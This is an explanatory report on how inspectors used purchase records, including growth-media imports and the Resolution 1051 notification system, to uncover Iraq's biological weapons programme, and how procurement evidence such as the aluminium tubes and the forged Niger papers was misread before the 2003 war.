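The choice of media was odd too. The division had bought large quantities of only a few types, and these were not the types hospitals used most. The media it bought were suitable for growing bacteria that Iraq had admitted to studying at Salman Pak.

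Iraq said the excessive quantities and the large packages were a single mistake. But throughout the period, the Ministry of Health had bought suitably small amounts through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two types of media only months after the Import Division had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same types. UNSCOM also had information that Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, and it found further supplies in large packages.

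These later purchases probably explain why some accounts give a higher total. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a 2022 paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, puts imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes, of which inspectors found 22, leaving 20 missing. The figure of 39 tonnes covered only what the Import Division bought in 1988. If Iraq bought another three tonnes in 1989 and 1990, the total would rise from 39 to 42 and the missing amount from 17 to 20. This is an inference, because The Trench gives no breakdown by year.

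UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) records that Iraq destroyed some 28 tonnes of growth media and other chemical ingredients under UN supervision in 1996, when it also demolished Al Hakam. Because this figure covers more than growth media, it cannot be included in the same sum as the other two.

### Orders that Iraq denied

Some of the sellers' evidence concerned goods that may never have reached Iraq. Al Hakam had an animal house with an expensive system for filtering the air going in and out. UNSCOM thought this made sense for experiments with infectious agents but not for the feed plant Iraq described. Iraq replied that the filters stopped animal diseases from spreading. A potential supplier then told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building at the site. Iraq denied placing the order. When inspectors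 asked for the building's ventilation plan, Iraq said it had lost that page.

US intelligence officials had also mentioned an attempt to buy ventilation equipment when they briefed UNSCOM in October 1994, according to Smithson. They referred to a "Project 324" but did not know its purpose or location. If this was the same order, the supplier provided the address that the officials did not have.

Another potential supplier confirmed that the Import Division had tried to order bacterial strains suited to weapons, which Iraq also denied. Inspecting Iraqi warehouses could not have settled either dispute, but the failed orders showed what Iraq had wanted.

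Iraq changed its account when inspectors had evidence of completed purchases. It admitted that the division had bought four filling machines in 1989, supposedly for making biological pesticides at Salman Pak. It then claimed that bombing had destroyed the machines, although it had earlier said that it had moved all equipment out of Salman Pak before the air war and lost none. UNSCOM also established that Iraq had falsified the end-user certificate for a fermenter bought for Al Hakam by naming a different site and organisation.

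UNSCOM concluded in April that Iraq had obtained or tried to obtain everything it needed to produce biological warfare agents. It saw a "high risk" that Iraq had already used some of what it bought to produce them.

### The admission and the defection

UNSCOM saw no point in trying to verify Iraq's March 1995 declaration because it differed so much from UNSCOM's own evidence. In May and June, UNSCOM asked Iraq to explain the evidence and make a final disclosure. Iraq promised to provide information in late June or early July, but only if it saw progress towards its return to the international community.

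On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme from April 1986 to September 1990 and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It still denied putting them into weapons. According to JTA, Rihab Taha, the scientist Iraq acknowledged as the head of its biological work, made the admission.

The growth media were only part of the pressure on Iraq. Inspectors had questioned its scientists, studied the layout of Al Hakam and, in January 1995, watched footage of a worker there in protective clothing. Iraq also wanted relief from sanctions. But the missing media were especially hard to explain because Iraq had itself acknowledged the purchase and declared how much the hospitals used.

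UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and media consumption to account for the missing tonnes. The April report had listed 39 tonnes imported, 22 found and 17 missing, so Iraqi officials knew how much they had to explain. After using these figures to get an admission, UNSCOM could no longer use them as a secret test of whether the next declaration was true.

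Iraq formally submitted that declaration on 4 August. General Hussein Kamel, who had controlled the Technical Research Centre, left Iraq later that month. On 17 August Iraq told UNSCOM to disregard the declaration and gave a very different account.

Iraq now admitted that it had filled 25 missile warheads and 157 aerial bombs with biological agents, and said that it had destroyed them all in 1991. It also admitted to additional agents and to production at two more civilian facilities, a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and an agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah. The Trench's summary dates the admission of weaponisation to July, but UNMOVIC and the UN reports in FAS's chronology place it after the defection. On that chronology, inspectors obtained the admission of bulk production before Kamel defected, while Iraq admitted to making weapons, as they had suspected, only after he left.

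### Israel's documents and Oxoid's file

Accounts differ over which record was decisive. UNMOVIC credits the sales figures of a supplier that inspectors had identified from original packaging. Inspectors used those figures to press Iraq for a disclosure. The New York Times, as summarised by JTA, credited Israel with providing copies of documents on 10 tons of growth media that Oxoid had sold to Iraq. It reported that inspectors might have had to clear Iraq without these documents.

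Smithson's notes, which draw heavily on interviews with former inspectors, cover both sources. In late May or early June 1994, Israeli officials told two UNSCOM staff members that Iraq had imported a large quantity of growth media. The inspection that found the Oxoid barrels began a few weeks later. The Israelis briefed UNSCOM again on 5 and 6 January 1995 and provided some documentation of a 39-tonne purchase. Barton read Oxoid's own file in April.

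Both accounts can therefore be true. Israel knew of the purchase before inspectors found the barrels, and its documents indicated a total that the inspectors could not have worked out from a few labels. The labels identified Oxoid without Israel's help, although the earlier tip may have made the team more alert to growth media. Inspectors could then check the sales against Oxoid's own file. UNSCOM had good reason to want evidence that did not come from Israel. It kept its relationship with Israel secret for fear that Iraq would use it for propaganda, and Iraq could have dismissed Israeli documents as the work of an enemy.

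The figures of 10 and 39 tonnes may also be consistent. Fluka had sold growth media to Iraq too, so the 10 tonnes may be all or part of Oxoid's share of the total.

We can infer little from UNMOVIC's failure to mention Israel, because its published history left out the names of countries and companies. According to the newspaper Dawn, Hans Blix, who by then headed UNMOVIC, justified protecting the companies by saying that they could be valuable sources for inspectors and would be unlikely to cooperate if publicly identified.

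Even without Israel's documents, UNSCOM would probably have reached Oxoid, because by January 1995 it already had the barrels, a growing understanding of the Import Division and a review that pointed to Al Hakam. It might have taken much longer to learn how much Iraq had bought in total. The suggestion that UNSCOM might have cleared Iraq without the documents is therefore harder to accept. Israel contributed more if it also supplied the company names in Ekeus's letters, but the available accounts do not establish whether it did.

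### What the purchases could not prove

The sales files did not show what had happened to the 17 missing tonnes. UNSCOM's inference that Iraq had used them to produce warfare agents was strong because Iraq's own hospital figures contradicted its explanation. If Iraq had instead declared a large civilian industry that used tonnes of media a year, inspectors would have had to examine that industry's production records before they could conclude much from the missing tonnes.

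The balance also did not show where Iraq had used the media. Inspectors visited the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah several times between 1991 and 1995 and recognised that it could produce warfare agents. But a foreign company had built the plant for a legitimate purpose, and the inspectors saw no changes to its original design. They did not learn of its role in the weapons programme until Iraq declared it in August 1995.

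Purchases of growth media also could not show that Iraq had filled weapons with biological agents. Iraq had mostly adapted its biological weapons from munitions in its chemical programme. In October 1991, chemical inspectors supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents without realising what they were. In 1992, inspectors saw fragments of destroyed biological munitions, which Iraq passed off as chemical ones.

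Even a genuine sales record could be wrong about the goods. Olsa's records listed two fermenters and six storage tanks for Iraq. According to Smithson, the company found it cheaper to send fermenters labelled as storage tanks than to make the tanks Iraq had requested. Anyone who relied on the paperwork would have underestimated Iraq's capacity to grow bacteria. Inspectors had to look at the vessels themselves, and some had trouble telling fermenters from tanks.

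Bacteria also complicated the material balance because they reproduce. Iraq declared that it had imported 103 vials of reference strains and used 13. Inspectors could count the unopened vials, but one opened vial was enough to start large-scale production, and Iraq could have distributed cultures grown from it anywhere in the country. UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for all such cultures.

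Growth media were easier to count because production used them up. Inspectors could use the missing tonnes to estimate how much agent Iraq might have made, but they could not establish how much it actually made. Iraq's admissions did not resolve this because Iraq lacked complete records of what it said it had destroyed in 1991. The media were still not fully accounted for when inspectors left in 1998, and the gap became part of the dispute over Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

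## Advance notice of exports to Iraq under Resolution 1051

Inspectors found Iraq's growth media about six years after Iraq had bought them. The Security Council wanted inspectors to learn of future purchases before the goods arrived. In October 1991 it asked UNSCOM, the IAEA and its sanctions committee to design a system for monitoring sales to Iraq. The Council approved the system in March 1996 in resolution 1051, the *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports*. Iraq and the exporter's government had to report any sale of listed dual-use goods before shipment. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every state.

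The designers planned the reporting system for the period after UN sanctions, which had banned most trade with Iraq since 1990, and wanted monitoring to be ready before the Council lifted them. But some dual-use goods, such as vaccines, were already entering Iraq legally, and a 1995 resolution created the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods and spare parts for its oil industry. The Council therefore introduced the system while sanctions were still in force.

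### Making the lists more specific

Governments could report sales reliably only if their companies knew which goods to report. In February 1994, UNSCOM consulted export control experts, including some from countries that had sold heavily to Iraq, and it sent the sanctions committee a proposal that May (UNSCOM, 1995). The committee's members broadly accepted the plan but wanted the lists of reportable goods to define dual-use items in technical terms. Iraq had also asked for more detail, and inspectors had found during their work that the lists needed revision. Experts reviewed new drafts in October 1994 and January 1995, and the Council received the final versions in March.

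A hypothetical list entry for "pumps" alone would cover the pumps in every waterworks. If the entry also specified a material and a minimum capacity, an exporter could check the manufacturer's data sheet to see whether a pump is covered.

Iraq still had to report more than exporting governments did. They had to report only items that the lists identified specifically, while Iraq also had to report goods that the lists described in general terms. An item that only Iraq reported could therefore be innocent, but one that only the exporting government reported was more suspicious, because Iraq had to report everything that exporting governments had to report.

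### Following one notification

Suppose an Iraqi state company orders listed pumps. *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (Eitel, 1995), which the chairman of the sanctions committee sent to the Council, gives the rules for reporting them. Iraq files a form with the inspectors' monitoring centre in Baghdad, which forwards it to a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit in New York. The unit gives the transaction a unique number, which Iraq passes on to the seller. The seller's government then files its own form, naming the supplier, the goods, the end user or recipient and the expected shipping date. The unit can use the shared number to match the two forms even if they describe the pumps differently.

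Customs specialists and clerks in the joint unit entered the forms in a database, and weapons experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA compared each order with what inspectors had seen in Iraq and what Iraq had declared. The experts could not veto a sale, but while sanctions lasted, each sale also needed the sanctions committee's approval. If Iraq seemed to be buying more than its civilian industry needed (39 tonnes of growth media would have been an obvious case), or goods of an unjustifiably high quality, the experts would first ask Iraq to stop. They could then recommend that all states make no new contracts for those goods.

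The exporting government reports again to confirm the pumps have left, and Iraq files a declaration when they arrive (UNSCOM, 1996). Inspectors may examine the pumps at the border, although the system's designers did not think every import needed inspection. Iraq has to keep the contract, shipping documents and letter of credit at the point of entry and at its National Monitoring Directorate, the agency that deals with the inspectors. Copies travel with the pumps to the factory.

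At the factory, inspectors tag the pumps where appropriate and add them to the site's record. Ekeus described these checks in a July 1995 letter that the UN Security Council approved together with the rules. He wrote that inspectors would also search anywhere else they had reason to expect listed goods, and might station staff at border crossings. The extent of the checks would depend partly on how well Iraq cooperated.

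Inspectors need these later checks because a buyer can divert goods long after delivery. UNSCOM had let Iraq keep three industrial chillers from Al Hakam, the biological weapons plant, on condition that hospitals used them (UNSCOM 1996). Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before moving tagged equipment, but it moved one chiller without notice and then said it was for a factory's production lines. UNSCOM installed a camera to watch it. The chillers had not come through the new reporting system, but inspectors would have used the same tags and notices to track the pumps.

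Finally, inspectors check whether the pumps appear in Iraq's half-yearly declaration of its dual-use equipment and activities. The exporter's report is useful because it does not pass through the Directorate. UNSCOM (1997) often found that Iraqi facilities had given the Directorate accurate information, but that someone had manipulated it before it reached the inspectors. For equipment that Iraq already owned, there was no new exporter's report to compare with the declaration. In the six months to April 1997, inspectors visited sites with several hundred pieces of undeclared dual-use equipment.

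The rules also covered transshipment. If a country learned that the destination of listed goods had changed to Iraq while they were in transit or in a bonded warehouse, where customs holds goods before import, it had to tell the joint unit. But a government could report only what it knew, so a broker who named a false destination throughout would not have triggered a report. As a deterrent, the rules created a "strong presumption" that any unreported import found in Iraq was for a banned purpose, which meant it could be destroyed or removed.

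### Small volumes, 1996 to 1998

Iraq's duty to report began in May 1996 and other governments' in October. Only one government said that it would not be ready.

Based on its own and outside studies, UNSCOM had planned for no more than 2,000 shipments of dual-use goods in a normal year. By October 1997, it had received notice of only some 75 transactions in total (UNSCOM 1997). About 50 more followed in the next six months, and another 60 or so in the six months after that, some of which were only potential sales. The last two figures total about 110 in a year, or 5.5 per cent of the planning estimate. The comparison is rough because one transaction could involve several shipments, and the estimate was for trade without sanctions.

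Even this volume strained the system. A member state had provided the database, but the joint unit lacked office space for the experts who were supposed to use it. UNSCOM's staff had tripled since 1991, while its space at UN headquarters had not grown. In Baghdad, the group that checked imports carried out about 130 inspections in the six months to October 1997, more than the number of transactions reported since the system began. Besides meeting expected deliveries, the group must have made many visits to look for unreported goods or to learn how imports worked.

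By April 1998, UNSCOM had concluded that it could not fully carry out the existing procedures without significantly more resources (UNSCOM 1998). The import group had five inspectors that October. If its workload had grown in proportion to trade, it would have needed about 90 inspectors to handle 2,000 shipments a year. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the work would not have grown with trade, but it shows how far the system was from its intended scale.

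Most governments cooperated, but they still did not fully understand which goods to report. UNSCOM had based its lists partly on Iraq's past weapons programmes, so they overlapped with other export control lists but matched none of them. They also covered some very common goods. UNSCOM (1998) pointed out that Iraq held more than 2 million tonnes of sulphur, a listed chemical, and that the crop sprayers on the biological list belonged on farms all over the country. It hoped to clarify some entries and raise the quantity thresholds for reporting others. New technology had also made some listed items easier to obtain since 1991, and a similar list of AI chips would have the same problem.

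UNMOVIC's *Compendium* found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any of its declared imports in banned weapons programmes between 1996 and 1998. But inspectors noticed several cases in which Iraqi facilities had acquired listed foreign goods without reporting them. Iraq said the facilities had bought the goods from private Iraqi traders on the "local market".

These purchases exposed a weakness in a system designed for imports by the state. A factory could say it had imported nothing, because the trader had imported the goods. Inspectors discovered the purchases because they were visiting Iraqi facilities, and could not tell from them how many others they had missed.

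### Four years without inspectors

The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before US and British air strikes. Iraq sent no import notifications after 15 December, according to UNSCOM, and failed to submit the half-yearly declaration due in January. In March, an expert panel set up by the Council confirmed that monitoring had stopped. Its report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), restated the Council's view that having inspectors in the country gave the best assurance that Iraq was not rebuilding its weapons.

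Supplier governments continued to report their exports until inspectors returned in November 2002. The UN could learn that a company had sent pumps to Iraq, but not whether they had arrived or which factory was using them. Iraq had continued to fill in its own forms but did not hand them over until shortly before the inspectors returned, along with half-yearly declarations that gave totals for the missing years. Inspectors could then compare the two sides' reports, up to four years late.

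During those years Iraq rebuilt its foreign purchasing network. State trading companies under the Military Industrialization Commission opened branches abroad and worked with private traders in Iraq and other countries. They sometimes owned shares in the foreign companies. One of these state companies imported at least 380 SA-2 missile engines through a private Iraqi trader and a foreign trading company. The engines, made for a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile also called the Volga, went to Iraq's main missile establishment. The same company was also involved in buying missile guidance parts and test equipment through two foreign companies.

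Iraq used some of its missile purchases from this period to produce the Al Samoud 2, which UNMOVIC ruled a banned missile in February 2003. UNSCOM had told Iraq in November 1997 that it could not use certain Volga parts in an earlier version of the Al Samoud, but Iraq disagreed and continued. UNSCOM had begun tagging Iraq's Volga missiles in 1996, after Iraq admitted to secretly converting some to hit ground targets. In December 1998 inspectors checked the tags on 249 of Iraq's missiles and found no banned changes.

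If inspectors had stayed, these tags would have made it harder for Iraq to take engines from its existing missiles unnoticed. Engines imported later would not have been tagged, so inspectors would have needed to find them at the missile plant or learn of the purchase from abroad. Once they had left Iraq, they had little chance of doing either.

Iraq also bought dual-use chemical and biological goods between 1999 and 2002, some of them outside the UN's procedures. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had used the goods for weapons, and Iraq later declared most of the purchases it had made outside the procedures.

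### The Goods Review List

In May 2002, Resolution 1409 changed how the Council approved civilian trade with Iraq. It introduced the Goods Review List, which combined the dual-use goods from the 1051 lists with other advanced technology and items useful for making conventional weapons. UNMOVIC and the IAEA now reviewed every application to sell goods to Iraq. If an application contained no listed or banned goods and the contract was in order, the UN office that ran Oil-for-Food approved it immediately. The sanctions committee had to decide only on applications that included listed goods.

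Inspectors had learned from the resolution 1051 system what to look for in Iraq, while the new procedure let the committee stop a sale before it happened and sped up ordinary civilian trade. However, for the procedure's first six months, inspectors were still absent from Iraq and could not check how buyers used the goods. The procedure also depended on someone submitting an application, which a company secretly selling missile engines would not have done.

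The Council abandoned the Goods Review List in 2003, when it lifted the sanctions on civilian trade after the US-led invasion. The 1051 reporting rules formally remained in force until the Council decided otherwise.

### Testing UNMOVIC's conclusion

UNMOVIC concluded that only a combination of national export controls, international notifications and on-site checks could give enough confidence that Iraq was not misusing dual-use goods. Iraq's history is a rough test of that conclusion, because different parts of the combination were missing at different times.

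| Period | Export controls | Advance notice | UN weapons inspectors in Iraq | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | Licensing in a growing number of countries | None | None | Iraq ran short of some goods but continued buying through brokers |
| 1991–early 1996 | UN sanctions | None | Yes | Dual-use goods entered without timely notice to inspectors; Iraq smuggled in missile guidance parts |
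| Late 1996–1998 | Sanctions with exemptions | From Iraq and exporters | Yes | No evidence that Iraq misused declared imports; some unreported purchases |
| 1999–November 2002 | Sanctions with exemptions | From exporters only | None | Iraq rebuilt its network and imported at least 380 missile engines |

The contrast between the last two periods is the best evidence for on-site checks. But the missile engines are weak evidence for or against the value of notifications. The UN had banned all sales of military equipment to Iraq, so nobody would have reported the engines even when the system was working fully. Inspectors at the missile plant would have had the best chance of finding them.

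The good record of 1996 to 1998 is also weaker evidence that the system worked than it looks. The system handled only a small number of transactions, all while sanctions were in force. UNMOVIC also found no evidence that Iraq used dual-use chemical or biological imports for weapons during the next four years, when there were no inspectors. Iraq may not have been trying to make such weapons in either period. But with inspectors present, the UN could check this at the time instead of years later.

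Iraqi facilities had begun to buy through private traders before the inspectors left in 1998, and UNMOVIC attributed the spread of the practice partly to the growing amount of money in Iraq's economy. Iraq might therefore have bought more outside the notification system even if the inspectors had stayed, although they would have found some of these purchases.

A government can report a sale only if it knows about it, and the 1051 rules suggested national licensing as one way to ensure this. Advance notice then lets inspectors go to the right factory instead of searching the whole country. UNSCOM complained in 1996 that, without timely information about imports, it was less able to make sure that Iraq was not misusing them. The evidence from Iraq therefore supports combining licensing, export notices and on-site checks, but on-site checks mattered most because only they could uncover purchases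 that both buyer and seller had hidden.

### Advance approval under the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also required advance approval. Under Security Council resolution 2231, a government had to submit a proposal to the Council before allowing a sale of listed nuclear or dual-use goods to Iran. A working group of the countries in the deal, including Iran, reviewed each proposal, normally within 20 working days. The Joint Commission, the deal's supervisory body, then sent the Council a recommendation, which took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. The IAEA could check how Iran used equipment made specially for nuclear purposes, and the exporting government could check how Iran used dual-use goods.

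Governments submitted only around 50 proposals. Most were approved, some were withdrawn, and the rest failed. Few new proposals arrived after the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which discouraged companies from trading with Iran. Inspectors would have needed evidence beyond the low total to tell whether Iran was buying little or buying elsewhere.

The procurement channel ended in 2025. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of UN sanctions in August, and the earlier resolutions, which banned most such sales, came back into force in late September. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as legally invalid, but they held that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which would also have ended the channel.

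## Procurement evidence misread before the 2003 Iraq war

While inspectors were out of Iraq between 1998 and 2002, foreign governments had to judge its weapons programmes from old accounts, reports of purchases abroad and what their spies could learn. In a joint estimate in October 2002, the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. A commission appointed by the US president later found that all of these judgements were wrong. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's 2005 report, the agencies got little right except that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range.

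Procurement evidence contributed to these mistakes. Analysts took gaps in Iraq's accounts as signs of hidden weapons and misjudged why Iraq wanted a large number of aluminium tubes. They also failed to check papers about a uranium sale by Niger, and the papers turned out to be forged.

### From missing items to hidden weapons

In June 1998 UNSCOM made a short list of priority questions, mostly about weapons it could not account for. The version in its January 1999 report included the 550 lost mustard shells, the discrepancy of 6,000 chemical bombs and about 50 missile warheads whose remains inspectors had not found. UNSCOM also doubted Iraq's claim that it had never put the nerve agent VX into weapons, because laboratories had found traces of VX breakdown products on destroyed warheads. UNSCOM could not draw up a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either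 side of the balance.

UNMOVIC took up these questions again when inspections resumed. Its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), completed two weeks before the invasion, sorts about 100 open questions into 29 groups and suggests what Iraq could do to resolve each group. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons and concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991".

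| Weapons | UNSCOM's open questions, January 1999 | UNMOVIC's open questions, March 2003 | Findings after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The whole programme | About 10,000 litres of anthrax; two components of growth media | No stockpiles; no sign of weapons research after 1991 |
| Chemical | Missing shells and bombs; VX | Mustard, VX and other agents; munitions; equipment | No substantial stockpiles; no credible sign of new production |
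| Missiles | Warheads, propellant and seven Iraqi-built missiles | Earlier questions, plus new missiles and almost 500 imports with poorly identified suppliers | Iraq had deployed missiles that exceeded the permitted range |

By 2003 inspectors knew much more about the growth media than they had in 1995, when 17 of 39 tonnes, or 44 per cent, were missing. UNMOVIC had documents for imports of about 43 tonnes and could account for the total to within a few per cent, though even 3 per cent would be about 1.3 tonnes. UNSCOM had also supervised the destruction of about 1.4 tonnes of media components that nobody had identified. Iraq said it had lost some of one ingredient, and UNMOVIC calculated that this amount would have been enough to produce another 7,000 litres of anthrax. UNMOVIC saw little point in pressing Iraq for better figures on that ingredient, because they were unlikely to make the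 accounting more precise.

The same balance also made it less likely that Iraq had produced a large undeclared quantity of botulinum toxin. UNMOVIC estimated from the capacity of Iraq's fermenters that Iraq could have made 7,000 undeclared litres, but the missing growth media would not have been enough for a significant quantity. The import records therefore put a lower maximum on production than the equipment did.

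UNMOVIC's most alarming conclusion was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had escaped destruction and might still exist. Iraq had declared that it made 8,445 litres and destroyed what was left at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq's stock of biological agents had been 7,000 litres larger than declared, and thought the extra was probably all anthrax. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax at the Al Dawrah vaccine plant, and a scientist there said the fermenters had been running in January 1991. UNMOVIC also believed that Iraq had moved its bulk stocks away from Al Hakam before the Gulf War and was unlikely to have brought them back to a site that inspectors might visit at any time. It therefore thought the destruction Iraq described had probably not happened.

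This was good evidence that Iraq's account was false, but much weaker evidence that Iraq still had the anthrax, which it could have destroyed somewhere else. A long chain of plausible steps can also lead to a doubtful conclusion. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80 per cent likely that Iraq made the extra anthrax. The analyst gives the same chance to each later step, assuming the earlier ones are true: that Iraq moved the stock, that it did not bring it back, and that it then kept it. The chance that all four are true is:

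*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41*

Even a hidden stock might no longer have been usable, depending on the agent. UNMOVIC noted that Iraq's sarin, a nerve agent, fell below Iraq's own minimum purity within 3 to 12 months. Mustard lasted much longer. Inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells in 1997 and 1998 whose contents were still at least 94 per cent pure. UNSCOM therefore had good reason to keep asking about the other 550 shells, but it did not know whether they still existed.

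Intelligence agencies mistakenly inferred from gaps in Iraq's accounting that it still had weapons stockpiles. The gaps were real, and the Security Council's rules required Iraq to explain them, so the Council had reason not to certify that Iraq had disarmed while questions remained unanswered. The agencies, however, had to estimate what Iraq actually had. According to the *Case Study*, they started partly from Iraq's failure to account for its old stocks and ended up in effect requiring evidence that Iraq did not have weapons.

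The Iraq Survey Group also left some questions open. It searched after widespread looting, and poor security cut short its inquiry into whether Iraq had moved weapons material to Syria. Its *Prewar Movement of WMD Material Out of Iraq* calls the results inconclusive. The group learned of small laboratories run by the Iraqi intelligence service, and of Iraqi work in the 1990s on home-made growth media, which no foreign supplier could have reported. It found no direct evidence that Iraq had used those media to grow anthrax. These findings leave some doubt about small-scale activity but do not support the agencies' accounts of large stocks.

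### The aluminium tubes

Iraq tried to buy the tubes. In early 2001 it sought 60,000, made of high-strength aluminium to very tight tolerances, according to a book passage quoted by National Review that sets out the CIA's side of the argument. Authorities in the Middle East seized tubes that June. An Iraqi agent tried to get them released by claiming they were for making racing-car parts in Lebanon. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose.

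The tubes were dual-use items. Each was 81 millimetres in diameter and about 90 centimetres long, and the UN's monitoring plan listed tubes of this type because they might serve as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for this purpose. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), the analysts concluded from the size of the order that Iraq planned a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges. Nuclear experts at the US Energy Department disagreed, but most of the intelligence agencies sided with the CIA, and the October 2002 estimate used the tubes as its main evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

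The other explanation was that Iraq wanted the tubes as bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets, which it had copied from an Italian design. It had declared these rockets to inspectors in 1996, and their tubes had the same dimensions and material. Iraq had more than 66,000 such tubes at that time, so an order for another 60,000 was consistent with the rocket programme. The Washington Post (2003) reported that Iraq had imported the same tubes in the 1980s and that the new ones had an inscription that included the word "rocket".

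After IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they visited the places where Iraq made and stored the rockets, took samples of the tubes, interviewed staff and read the purchase contracts. On 27 January 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, presented *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Security Council. It gave the preliminary finding that the tubes fitted Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets, and would not be suitable for centrifuges unless Iraq modified them.

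The purchase contracts showed what Iraq had asked for but not why an ordinary rocket needed such precise tubes, so the inspectors examined design documents, procurement records and committee minutes that Iraq gave them. ElBaradei reported the findings on 7 March in a second statement, also called *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies performed badly, the project stalled several times, and successive committees changed the specifications. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not intended for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

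Iraq could have doctored these papers, but it would have needed to invent a consistent history covering more than 15 years and make it match a stock of tubes that inspectors had seen in 1996, long before the dispute. After the invasion, investigators could question the people involved without interference from the Iraqi government. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* volume concludes that the purchase is "best explained" by the rockets, and it offers explanations for most of the details that had suggested centrifuges.

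| Detail | Why it suggested centrifuges | Explanation found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Very tight tolerances | They seemed stricter than a rocket required | A committee tightened them in 2000 to make the rockets more accurate |
| Strict shipping requirements | The tubes seemed too valuable for rockets | Older tubes had corroded in outdoor storage |
| A test by Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission | It suggested a nuclear customer | A company that made the rockets had asked for the test |
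| Interest from senior officials | It suggested a programme of national importance | The defence ministry wanted rockets for launchers it already had |

Some details still did not fit the rocket explanation. The committee cut the permitted variation in a tube's weight from 150 grams to 30, although Iraq had made rockets for years with less precise tubes. In the last months before the war, the committee accepted lower-quality tubes made in Iraq while still trying to buy the precise ones abroad. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic momentum. One Iraqi engineer had also set a limit twice as strict as the rocket needed, to ensure the tubes passed military inspection.

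None of the officials interviewed admitted to any purpose for the tubes other than rockets. Some might have had reason to lie, but the former head of the centrifuge programme gave a practical reason for doubting the nuclear explanation. He said his team had needed two and a half years to understand the foreign design it used before 1991, and that he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying to change its size. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that anyone had tried to design a centrifuge around the tubes.

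The agencies had therefore misjudged the purpose of the purchase. According to the *Case Study*, analysts concentrated on whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. Any dual-use item would pass that test. They needed to ask whether centrifuges or rockets better explained the evidence, and the tubes' match with Iraq's existing rockets was already on record.

### The Niger papers

Several governments gave the IAEA documents about an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) described them as a key piece of evidence linking Iraq to a nuclear weapons programme. The story was plausible because Iraq had bought uranium from Niger in 1981 and had not reported all of it to the IAEA, and an Iraqi official had visited Niger in February 1999.

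The IAEA asked Iraq and Niger about the deal, and both denied it. The denials proved little, because each government would have had a motive to hide a real sale. The agency then compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of letters from various parts of Niger's government. It concluded that the papers were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Democracy Now!, the forgers had made fairly crude mistakes, including some names and titles that did not match the people who held office at the time.

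The IAEA checked the documents quickly once it had copies. On 27 January, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency did not have enough information about the alleged uranium purchases and would like more. He announced the result on 7 March. If the copies arrived after his January statement, as his request suggests, the check took at most 39 days, including questioning two governments.

In this case the agencies had failed to check whether the record was genuine. The decisive test required real letters from the supplier state but no access to Iraq, so other governments could have tried it earlier. The same Washington Post report says US intelligence had reviewed the papers extensively, and quotes a US official: "We fell for it." The *Case Study* lists the failure to authenticate documents among the causes of the mistaken nuclear estimate.

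The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) notes that proving the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium, and says that the agency would keep investigating. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The former head of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme said that Iraq had had only two contacts with Niger since 1998. In one, an Iraqi ambassador invited Niger's president to visit. In the other, a minister from Niger came to Baghdad to ask for oil products. Investigators found an unsigned oil contract from June 2001 that supported his account of the minister's visit.

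They also found a May 2001 letter in which Iraq's embassy in Nairobi told Baghdad that it had turned down a real offer of uranium, supposedly from the Congo, from a Ugandan businessman. The embassy had told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials and was under sanctions. The letter is better evidence than a public denial because Iraqi officials wrote it for their own government and had no reason to expect that inspectors would read it.

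### Why the evidence of 1995 was stronger

UNSCOM had also relied on purchase records and an unexplained gap when it correctly concluded in 1995 that Iraq had made biological weapons agents. Its evidence came from independent sources: barrels in an Iraqi warehouse, sales files in Europe, documents from Israel and Iraq's own figures for hospital use. If someone had forged the Israeli documents, the European sales files would probably have exposed the forgery. The Niger papers had no such support, and the IAEA found no other indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium.

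UNSCOM had also compared Iraq's innocent explanation with what its hospitals used and found a large mismatch. Inspectors tested the rocket explanation for the tubes in the same way, and it held up because the new order was about the size of the stock Iraq had already held for its rockets.

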